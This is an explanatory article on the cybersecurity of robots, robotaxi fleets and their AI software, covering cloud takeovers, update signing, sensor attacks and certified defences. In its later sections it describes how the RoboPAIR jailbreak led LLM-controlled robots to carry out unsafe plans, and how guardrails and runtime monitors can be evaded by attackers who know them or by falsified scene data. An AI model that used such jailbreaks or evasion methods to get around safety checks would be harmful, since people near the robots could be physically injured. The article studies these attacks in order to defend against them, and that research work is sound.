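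Many factories also use a separate PC to calculate a robot arm's movements. *Robot Motion Servers*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), relays advice to set up the network between this PC and the robot's controller correctly. If the controller accepts movement commands from any computer that can reach it, an attacker can move the arm without breaking into the controller.

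### What the vulnerability counts measure

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the results of its first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November. The table shows the 255 records that concern robots specifically.

| Finding | Records | Share |
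|---|---|---|
| Open to attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

Of the 255 robot records, 128 have no confirmed fix and 167 describe flaws that can be attacked without a login. At least 40 records must therefore have both problems, and as many as 128 could. The share with a confirmed fix is 49.8% for robots and 90% for AI software. The robot figure is a minimum, because some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it.

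The group has a commercial connection to VicOne, which sells security products. Its listing on CTFtime, a website for hacking contests, names the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as organisers of the group's hacking village. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but judging physical safety involves more opinion than checking whether there is a login.

None of these figures is a rate of attack. The expected number of successful attacks through a flaw is roughly

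machines an attacker can reach × attempts per machine × chance that an attempt succeeds

A record in the database mainly describes the last of these. It may concern a prototype in three laboratories or a product in a million homes. The figures also do not mean that 65.5% of robots are open to attack, because researchers choose which robots to examine. A popular, affordable robot such as the Go2 is easy for them to buy, so it will have more records than an expensive one that may be just as insecure.

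Severity scores don't show whether attackers have used a flaw. CISA rated the technical impact of the Universal Robots flaw as "total" and its exploitation as "none", according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026). The Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software, has had 33 published flaws since 2020, according to *openrobotics robot operating system Vulnerabilities*. Attack methods are public for 22 of them, but none is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

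This is fairly good evidence that attacks on robots are still much rarer than the flaws would allow. It's weaker evidence that they don't happen, because an attack can't be recorded unless someone notices it. Qiao mentions a foot injury from an out-of-control robot, and a four-legged robot that ran into children at a conference in Beijing, without attributing either to an attacker. A takeover and a malfunction would look alike to a bystander, and investigators could tell them apart only from records the intruder couldn't alter.

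### AI tools that find robot flaws

Robots used to be protected partly because few people knew how to attack them. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that generative AI has removed this protection. They used an AI agent called CAI to look for flaws in consumer robots, including robot lawnmowers, window cleaners and powered exoskeletons. IOActive (2026), a security company with a contributor to the study, explains that the agent received only each product's name and access to it, without documentation or earlier research.

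There is good evidence that an agent can find flaws in such products, but it does not show that anyone could now do the same. Experienced robot hackers, including Laflamme, helped run the agent, and they know which results to trust and what to try when it gets stuck. Alias Robotics, which built CAI, also took part in the study and benefits if customers believe that the threat has grown.

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer outside the security industry, was using AI to build his own remote control for a DJI robot vacuum when he accidentally found that he could control about 6,700 of them through DJI's cloud service. SlashGear described the case in *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*.

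Current models also seem well suited to finding the mistakes robot makers make, such as a cloud service that gives out another owner's key or an administration page without a password. These are logic bugs, in which software runs smoothly but does something it shouldn't. Older automated tools can miss them because they mostly send a program unusual data and wait for it to crash. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known logic bugs when given only the code. They also found more than a hundred new errors in one part of Linux, the operating system many robots run on. The test used ordinary software instead of robots, and having the source code made it easier than examining a finished product from outside.

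Manufacturers can use the same tools before a robot goes on sale, and they have the advantage of access to their own code. They then have to fix the flaws the tools find and install the fixes on robots already in use. If AI doubled the number of robot flaws researchers publish and manufacturers fixed no more than they do now, the share with a confirmed fix would fall from about half to about a quarter.

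## Cloud services, updates and remote operation of whole fleets

An intruder on a fleet's servers may be able to command every machine without breaking into any of them, because the machines already accept messages from those servers. Root access to one robot gives an intruder control of only that robot and perhaps a few nearby.

### What a fleet's servers do

A robotaxi's perception, planning and control run on board. The servers do the work that involves many cars at once or needs a person.

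| Service | What it does | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checks which car, employee or app is sending a message | Pose as the operator or as another car |
| Maps | Sends cars stored maps and road closures | Mark open roads as closed, or closed ones as open |
| Dispatch | Assigns passengers and destinations | Gather cars in one place |
| Software updates | Installs new code and models | Change how every car drives |
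| Telemetry | Collects positions, faults and recordings | Track passengers or hide faults from staff |
| Remote help | Connects a car to a person | Give bad answers, or none |

The other five services depend on identity. Each car typically holds a secret key and a certificate, a signed file that links the key to that car. In mutual authentication, the car and the server each prove they hold the right key before exchanging anything else.

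The US robotaxi company May Mobility told Senator Edward Markey that it requires mutual authentication for connections to its vehicles and blocks expired or unauthorised commands. (Markey's office published the letter in the same file as Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from the driverless-truck company Aurora.) Commands should expire because a genuine instruction to proceed may be dangerous a minute later if someone has stepped into the road.

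### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person advises the car, but the car's own software does the driving. For example, a car whose lane is blocked by a removal van might stop and send pictures and a proposed path around it. The assistant then approves the path or suggests another. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over the network. Someone who hijacks an employee's account therefore gains much more control over a car that allows remote driving than over one that allows only remote assistance.

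In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US companies what their remote staff can do. The table draws on their answers, published in the letters and in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delays are for messages travelling one way.

| Company | What it says remote staff can do | Delay it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Make suggestions, which the car can reject | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
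| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | None given |
| Zoox | Give guidance, which the car ignores if it is unsafe | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | None given |

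None of the companies would tell Markey how often staff step in. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% now, but that drop in share doesn't show whether the total number of sessions has fallen. The inquiry didn't cover Chinese operators such as Apollo Go and Pony AI.

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort, according to TechSpot. Two of its robotaxis have crashed in Austin under remote control, each with a safety monitor but no passengers aboard. In July 2025 a remote operator drove one over a kerb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

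The speed limit reduces the danger from delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph (16 km/h) and 4.2 metres at 50 km/h.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant mistakenly gave it incorrect information. An impostor could give the same information on purpose. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but if it asked for help because it couldn't interpret the scene, it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong interpretation.

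Senator Markey's letter warned that hostile actors might physically seize an overseas assistance centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", as quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). The companies' answers suggest a smaller danger. Waymo is the only company with remote staff abroad, about half of its total, and they can't drive the cars. Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars, but none work abroad. Intruders in a Waymo centre could still give bad answers to many cars, or leave them all waiting.

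### One fault in 3,000 cars

Suppose an operator has 3,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is

3,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.3 a day

Now suppose the cars never fail separately, but a shared fault, such as a bad update, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping them all on a given day. The expected number of cars stopped per day is again 0.3, but the risk is very different because they would all stop at once.

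| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a day | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Days without any failure | 74% | 99.99% |
| Usual number of cars on a day with a failure | 1 | 3,000 |
| Standard deviation of the daily number | 0.55 | 30 |

If cars fail independently, the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is about one in a trillion, and a recovery crew that can fetch 20 cars an hour would rarely be busy. After the shared fault, the same crew would need 150 hours to clear the streets.

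An average failure rate per car or per mile can't distinguish these two fleets. A real fleet has both kinds of fault, and its cars may share software, maps, a mobile network, a cloud provider and a team of remote assistants. The shared fault would happen about once in 27 years if it occurred at random, but an attacker who can trigger it can choose when it happens.

### Robot vacuums that accepted strangers' commands

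Household robots provide the clearest examples of one machine's credentials working on others. In 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 extracted the certificate that a Shark robot vacuum used to connect to SharkNinja's service on Amazon's cloud. SharkNinja had not restricted the certificate to that machine, so anyone holding it could also send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region. Tom's Hardware reports that these commands ran with root access.

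A server should accept a command only if

the sender's certificate is genuine, and this sender may control this machine

The first condition is authentication and the second is authorisation. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State calls the case a classic confusion of the two. Better encryption would not have helped, because the certificate was genuine.

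Tokay0 tested the attack on two vacuums he had bought. He gained control of the second one and, on models with the necessary hardware, could access the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He also monitored one Amazon cloud region for 24 hours and counted more than 1.5 million serial numbers, of which about 674,000 gave a reply associated with the command function. That is an estimate of how many machines the flaw might have exposed. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had exploited the flaw.

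He reported the flaw on 1 March, and SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July, 20 weeks later. The company corrected the one server setting in its cloud service that had exposed all these vacuums, which protected them all without owners having to install anything.

In February, Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained control of other people's DJI Romo vacuums. DJI's servers accepted his vacuum's access token for thousands of others in more than 20 countries, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Unitree's cloud service also failed to check ownership, and gave out the keys to other owners' robots.

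Australia's ABC News reported that strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities in May 2024 and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. One vacuum chased its owner's dog. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites. A four-digit PIN was also meant to protect the camera and remote control, but researchers had shown in December 2023 that only the phone app checked the PIN, so an attacker could bypass it by not using the official app.

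### What Ruter found in a Yutong bus

The manufacturer's own access can also be a risk. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside radio signals could not interfere. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus for software updates and diagnostics through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. The connection gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates over the air. Ruter also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use, which the provider has since fixed.

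Ruter found no way for the buses to send video to anyone, because their cameras had no internet connection. It also reported no way to steer a bus remotely. It reported no sign that Yutong had misused its access, but what Yutong could do with that access still matters to a city that runs many of these buses.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said its communication unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that the updates affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

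The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because cutting a bus's power could stop it even if the communication unit had no link to the brakes or steering. But Yutong's description of its updates is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding of access to the power system, and neither has published enough technical detail to resolve the discrepancy.

Ruter is adding a firewall and a delay so that its staff can examine updates before they reach a bus. This is fairly easy because the bus has only one connection to the outside. Ruter expects buses to become harder to isolate as they gain driver assistance and autonomy. Sustainable Bus points out that the risk comes from over-the-air updates, which a new Mercedes bus also has, and not from the country of manufacture. Governments that restrict imports of connected vehicles mainly worry about who can compel the manufacturer to use its access.

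### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent so many requests at once that staff couldn't keep up.

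When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them,

cars waiting = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). If all of them are on duty and each request takes two minutes, they can answer 35 requests a minute. If 50 arrive every minute, 300 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next car to ask will wait almost nine minutes. The waiting cars also block others, which may then need help themselves. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. Software that treats each car separately could make this difficult.

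The best figures are in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Waymo counted 1,593 stops of more than two minutes by its 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The car eventually drove on in 96% of cases. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, writes that people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 of the others. It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

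The stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and a public transport vehicle by 41. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo to let other crews through. At another fire, a Waymo completely blocked a street, and a dispatcher was still on hold with the company 21 minutes after the city had told operators to keep their cars away. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. During this time, the city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

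Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but this did not remove the cars from the streets, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. SFMTA warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably recorded too few incidents.

A fire, not an attack, caused the power cut, and Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. But the event shows how someone could disrupt a fleet without entering its servers, by creating a situation in which many cars request help at once. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts and introduced a system for prioritising problems. At a hearing in March 2026 it apologised, but would not disclose how many cars it has per remote assistant. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require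 backup remote staff for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

In 2026, a system malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. The cars were reportedly from Baidu's Apollo Go. Engadget doesn't describe the stoppage as an attack. It also doesn't identify what failed, so this case is weaker evidence than San Francisco about how a fleet breaks down.

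Losing the connection can also stop a fleet. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that can't reach a remote assistant in time enters a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. That is sensible for one car with a poor signal, but if the mobile network fails across a city, hundreds of cars may look for somewhere to stop at once.

### Signed and staged updates

Over-the-air updates let an operator correct a fault quickly. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. The remedy was a software update, and the cars stayed in service (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). An attacker who controls the update service could spread harmful software just as quickly.

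Operators can sign updates just as developers sign models, so that a car installs only files with a valid signature. An intruder who controls the update server can block updates but can't forge one without the signing key. The signature also has to cover the version number, and the car must refuse older versions. Otherwise the intruder could send a genuine old update with a known flaw.

A signature doesn't show that an update works, so careful operators install it in stages, beginning with a few cars. If a fault appears on average once in 100 days of driving by one car, the chance of seeing it is

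1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of cars multiplied by the number of days. Thirty cars tested for two days give a 45% chance, while 300 cars give 99.8%. The larger trial exposes ten times as many cars to the fault, but still only a tenth of a fleet of 3,000.

Releasing updates in stages works much less well against sabotage. Someone who writes a malicious update can make it behave normally until a date when every car will have it, and a trial before that date would find nothing, however long it ran. Staging also delays urgent security fixes, leaving the rest of the fleet with the flaw during testing.

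### Stolen keys and dishonest insiders

An attacker who steals the signing key can sign their own software, and the cars' signature check will accept it as genuine. The attacker still has to deliver the software, for instance through the update server. Operators can keep the key in a hardware device that signs files without releasing the key. This prevents the key from being copied, but an intruder who can send files to the device may still get them signed.

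An insider may not need the key, because a programmer can add harmful code before the update is signed, and the operator may then sign it unknowingly. An outsider who breaks into the build system can do the same. Intruders did this in 2020 to SolarWinds, a US maker of network management software. They added code while the company's computers were assembling an update, SolarWinds signed the update, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

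One defence is to require several people to approve each update, each with their own key. If an attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining any one key and the operator requires two out of three, the attacker's chance is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = about 0.03%

This assumes the three keys are independent. If all three people use the same office network, one intrusion might expose every key, and the chance could be close to 1% again. Approvers also have to examine the code they sign, because three valid signatures on code nobody has read offer little protection against an insider.

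Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates, divides the work between two servers. One lists all approved software, signed with keys that the operator can keep offline. The other chooses which approved software each car should install, and its key must stay online. The car checks that the two agree, so someone who steals only the online key can't make it install unapproved software, but may still be able to choose an unsuitable combination of approved versions.

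An operator also needs a way to replace a stolen key. If the cars recognise only that key, the operator can't securely replace it over the air, because the thief can sign a replacement too. A separate master key, kept offline and used only to replace the others, avoids this problem. Without one, staff may have to visit every car.

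## Defences that keep a deceived or compromised machine safe

Signed updates keep attackers from replacing a machine's software, but they don't protect against a laser or sticker that deceives the machine, or a flaw that nobody has found yet. Designers therefore add defences that can still protect people when others fail.

| What has already failed | What can still help | What this defence depends on |
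|---|---|---|
| A sensor has accepted a false signal | Checks against other sensors and against physics | At least one sensor the attacker hasn't deceived |
| The checks have missed a misleading object | A model that withstands it | An object within the limits the designers assumed |
| A language model has accepted a harmful request | A guardrail that checks the plan | A correct description of the scene |
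| The machine is about to move dangerously | A monitor with a simple backup controller | Correct measurements |
| An intruder controls the main computer | A separate stop circuit | A circuit the intruder can't reach |

### Checks between sensors and against physics

Galileo's authentication shows who sent a message, while a consistency check tests whether a measurement fits the machine's other measurements. If a lidar places an object 20 metres ahead and, a tenth of a second later, 19 metres ahead, the object must be approaching at 10 metres a second. Radar measures speed separately, so if it gives 2 metres a second, one of the two sensors is wrong. Software can also reject a detected pedestrian who moves three metres in a tenth of a second, or a car whose size in the camera image doesn't match its distance. Such checks don't always show which sensor is wrong.

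Sensors can also disagree because data from one arrives late. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a dissertation from Virginia Tech, describes an attack called DejaVu that slightly delays one sensor's data. In a car moving at 50 km/h, a 0.2-second delay shifts a stationary object by 2.8 metres relative to the other sensors' data. The proposed defence, Aion, compares how data from different sensors changes over time and detects when the sensors are out of sync.

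Cameras with overlapping views can also be checked against one another. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) developed a detector that uses images from a car's left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments. One part of its network compares the cameras and another compares the moments. The detector classifies the images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects added to the image data.

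The team first measured how these attacks affect two end-to-end driving models in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence (0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for running a red light). Blurring every picture cut one model's score from 100 to 0.13. Blurring one picture in 11, or about two a second, still cut it to 36. The cars' lidar worked normally throughout. Results for the stripes were erratic, and the other model sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. All the scores come from one route of 1,130 metres, so small differences mean little.

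The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. The best older detector classified 98.1% correctly and had about 20 times as many parameters. Speed is not an obstacle, because the new detector takes only 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics processor.

The perfect score offers limited reassurance because the training data contained the same three attacks, simulated in the same way on a different route. Methods trained only on normal pictures detected the blur but could not distinguish the other two attacks from normal driving, so a fourth kind of attack might go undetected. There were no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, but if the samples were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 pictures a second. Sahu and colleagues did not test on a real car, and they left what the car should do after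 an alarm to future work.

### Attackers who know the defence

Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. This is a risky assumption for any product that people can buy and take apart. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can look for a change δ to the picture x that deceives the driving model without setting off the alarm:

maximise over δ: L( f(x + δ), y ) − λ × D(x + δ)

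L is the driving model's loss, as in the earlier attacks, D is the detector's alarm score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten published detectors with attacks designed specifically for them. Testing a new defence with old attacks mostly measures whether it stops attackers who don't know about it.

Sahu and colleagues argue that an attacker would need extremely precise sound or radio patterns to evade their detector. The argument is plausible for blur, which gives the attacker little control over individual pixels. It is weaker for ghost objects, because that attack already adjusts pixels one by one, though it also needs access to the image data.

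Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) reviewed 237 works in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* and judged defences by whether they run in real time, adapt to new attacks, produce interpretable results and use few resources. AD² does well on speed and resources, but its ability to adapt is untested. The reviewers also call industry practice against satellite spoofing and lidar attacks relatively mature, but that is hard to reconcile with the lidar tests Sato and colleagues published in the same year.

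### Adversarial training

If the checks miss an attack, the perception model has to cope with it. Adversarial training prepares the model by attacking it during training:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters. The inner part searches for the most damaging change δ within set limits, and the outer part adjusts the parameters so that the model still gives the correct output y. The two alternate thousands of times. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation as usual.

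Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the input changes that a search found, but a stronger search or a different kind of change may still defeat it. For example, a robot whose vision encoder was retrained in a similar way still failed two-thirds of its tasks under attack. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) concludes that there is "still a long way to go" before object detection for automated driving is robust.

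### What a patch certificate guarantees

Certified defences are backed by proof rather than experience with past attacks. The best-known one for stickers, *PatchCleanser* (2021), works with any image classifier. It classifies a picture many times, each time with a black square over a different part. The squares overlap so that at least one covers the whole sticker, wherever the attacker puts it.

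If all the answers agree, the software accepts that answer. If they don't, it takes the masked picture that produced each minority answer and adds a second mask in every possible position. A wrong answer caused by the patch changes when the second mask covers the patch, while the right answer, which came from a picture with the patch already covered, stays the same. The software returns a minority answer if it stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise returns the majority answer.

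To certify a picture, a tester takes a clean copy and tries every pair of masks. With 36 masks, including each mask paired with itself, this gives

36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs

If the classifier is right all 666 times, a theorem guarantees that the defence will return the correct label for that picture despite any patch up to the set size, whatever its position or content. This holds even if the attacker knows the model and the defence.

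Traffic signs are difficult to certify. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 pictures of German signs and assumed one square patch covering 2.4% of the picture. On a sign 60 centimetres wide that filled the picture, the patch would be about 9 centimetres square. A mask over the middle can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80, so with normal training the method certified hardly any signs. The team then trained the classifier on pictures covered by pairs of masks, so it learned to use whatever remained visible. The table shows the results for the larger of their two classifiers.

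| | Normal training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no patch, defence off | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Correct, no patch, defence on | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Correct with a calculated patch, defence off | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct with a calculated patch, defence on | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified against any patch of that size | 4.8% | 60.0% |

The 85.7% is for patches designed against the classifier without its defence. An attacker who designs patches against the whole system might do better, but could not push accuracy on these pictures below 60.0%. The method can't prove that the other 40% of signs are safe, but they are not necessarily vulnerable.

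This protection makes ordinary drives less safe, because the share of signs the system misreads when there is no attack rises from 0.8% to 6.3%. If a carmaker's cars rarely meet malicious stickers, the defence could easily cause more errors than it prevents, unless maps or remembered signs correct most of them.

The guarantee also covers only one patch, whereas the well-known altered stop sign carried several. *PatchCURE* (2023) reports some certified robustness against two patches covering 4% of a picture in total. PatchCleanser can also handle two patches, but with 36 masks the number of combinations to test would rise from 666 to almost 67,000. The guarantee doesn't apply if the detector fails to find the sign, and Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches.

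A tester can certify a model's answer only for a clean picture with a known label. On the road, the picture may already contain a patch, and the car has no label to compare. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) gives the example of a 50 km/h sign that existing methods can't certify because the model reads some masked copies as 100, even though it reads the original correctly. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first mask-based defence that can certify its answer for an already patched picture.

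Speed also matters, and PatchCleanser is slowest during an attack. It needs 36 classifications per sign when all the masked pictures agree, but up to 666 when they disagree. *PatchCURE* found that using fewer masks makes the software faster but lowers both ordinary and certified accuracy. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masks and reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's. Its tests used general photographs, so the gain may not carry over to signs.

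### RoboGuard and the tests that followed

A robot that perceives its surroundings perfectly can still do harm if its language model turns a harmful request into a plan. A guardrail checks that plan before the robot carries it out. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents one such guardrail, RoboGuard, from the five researchers who also developed the RoboPAIR jailbreak.

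RoboGuard starts with a few general rules, such as not harming people. A second language model receives these rules, a list of the robot's possible actions and a map of the places and objects that the robot has detected. It never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't reach it directly. The model reasons through each rule for the current scene and writes a precise condition in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. If a person were lying in a corridor labelled region_2, the condition might be

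G ¬ goto(region_2)

which means "at no time go to region_2". Conventional code then compares the robot's plan with all the conditions, step by step. If the plan breaks one, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies them.

In simulations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, RoboPAIR made the unguarded robot carry out unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attacker could observe RoboGuard's rules, conditions and map while refining the request. On a real wheeled robot, the rate fell from 100% to zero across 35 harmful requests, and all ten harmless tasks still worked. In one run, the robot was told to find a person and run into them. RoboGuard let it explore while its map was empty, then stopped it from approaching once a person appeared.

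The comparison between plan and conditions is mathematically sound, but a language model writes the conditions. Some failures occurred because the model did not identify a hammer as a possible weapon. Without step-by-step reasoning, the rate of unsafe plans in the office tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

Two later studies found RoboGuard less effective. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, tested it with attacks built on its original 70 harmful behaviours, and 5.7% succeeded. This rose to 10% when the attacker could observe RoboGuard's internal decisions. For 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed harmless and harmful steps, the rate was 9.3%. Chance could explain the difference between the 5.7% and the original rate, since 5.7% was only four requests and the original rate would predict one or two.

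Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to a wrong condition written by its model. In one case, the robot should have refused a request to leave an oven running with its door open, but the model had written a condition against switching the oven off. In another, the model forbade switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not carrying it away. They compared RoboGuard with their own method, RuleGraph, which let no attack through. The test used only 70 requests, so a true failure rate of about 4% would still be compatible with that result.

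Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guardrails on simulated household tasks. Attacks caused harm in 47.7% of cases without a guardrail and 23.9% with RoboGuard. The researchers credit RoboGuard's replanning for the reduction, but it intervened in only 18% of cases. Even if every intervention prevented harm, about 6 of the 24 percentage points of the reduction must have another cause. Household hazards such as fire and poisoning also differ from the dangers RoboGuard was first tested on.

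The most protective guardrail, RoboSafe, reduced harm to 5.8% but blocked 91% of harmless instructions, which would make a household robot nearly useless. Its checks also used object states supplied by the simulator, which a real robot would have to get from its own error-prone sensors.

### Runtime assurance

Guardrails of this kind check plans, and RoboGuard's own processing took an average of 7.6 seconds per task in the household tests. A robot arm that is already swinging towards someone's head needs a faster defence. Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller with a much simpler one, and works in a loop:

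1. The complex controller, for instance a neural network, proposes a movement.
2. A monitor calculates where this movement would take the machine by the next check, and whether the backup controller could still keep it safe from there.
3. If it could, the motors carry out the proposal.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor rejects the proposal and the backup controller takes over, perhaps simply to brake.
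5. The complex controller regains control only when the machine is well inside the safe region, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

The warehouse robot described earlier needs 1.05 metres to stop from 1.5 metres a second. If its monitor runs ten times a second, the robot moves another 15 centimetres between checks, so the backup controller has to take over no later than 1.2 metres from an obstacle. Engineers need to verify the monitor, the backup controller and the switching rule, which can be short, conventional programs, but not the neural network.

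Caution can also keep a car from finishing its route. One of the two driving models Sahu and colleagues tested has a safety controller, and this model generally lost less of its score under attack than the other. But even without an attack, it stopped unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time with 74% of the route completed.

A control barrier function makes the switching smoother, by limiting a movement instead of replacing it. The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state x that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary:

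h(x) ≥ 0

The controller must then always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

The closer the machine gets to the boundary, the more slowly it must approach. The constant α determines how abruptly the limit takes effect.

Suppose a robot approaches a person who is standing still, and has to stay at least 0.5 metres away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes

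v ≤ α × (d − 0.5)

With α at 1 per second, the robot may travel at 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and it must be stationary at 0.5 metres. To stay within this limit as it slows from 1.5 metres per second, the robot must brake at up to α × v, or 1.5 metres per second squared, which is the most its brakes can manage. With an α of 2, the robot could keep its speed for longer but would then need twice the braking it has. A real design also needs a margin for delay and for the person walking towards the robot.

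The software normally chooses the permitted movement closest to the one the AI proposed. Taheri and colleagues mention VLSA, which adds such a filter to a VLA. VLSA models the robot's gripper and nearby obstacles as ellipsoids and corrects the movement only when a collision is imminent.

### When the monitor has the same false data

The mathematics guarantees a safe distance only if d, the measured distance to the person, is correct. Suppose an attacker makes the person appear one metre farther away than they are, and both the AI and the monitor use this measurement. The robot's top speed is 1.5 metres a second.

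| True distance | Speed limit with correct data | Speed limit with false data |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 1.0 m/s |
| 0 (contact) | 0 | 0.5 m/s |

The robot hits the person at half a metre a second while the monitor still calculates h as 0.5, which counts as safe. RoboGuard has the same weakness. Ravichandran and colleagues warn that it would fail if its map of the scene were badly falsified.

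Designers can subtract the largest plausible measurement error from d. Allowing for an error of one metre would prevent this collision, but subtracting a margin wouldn't help if the attacker hid the person completely, because the monitor would have no distance to subtract it from. Giving the monitor a separate sensor, preferably one that measures in a different way, protects better. That sensor should send its data straight to the monitor, or an intruder in the main computer could falsify the data from both sensors.

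### Protecting the platform

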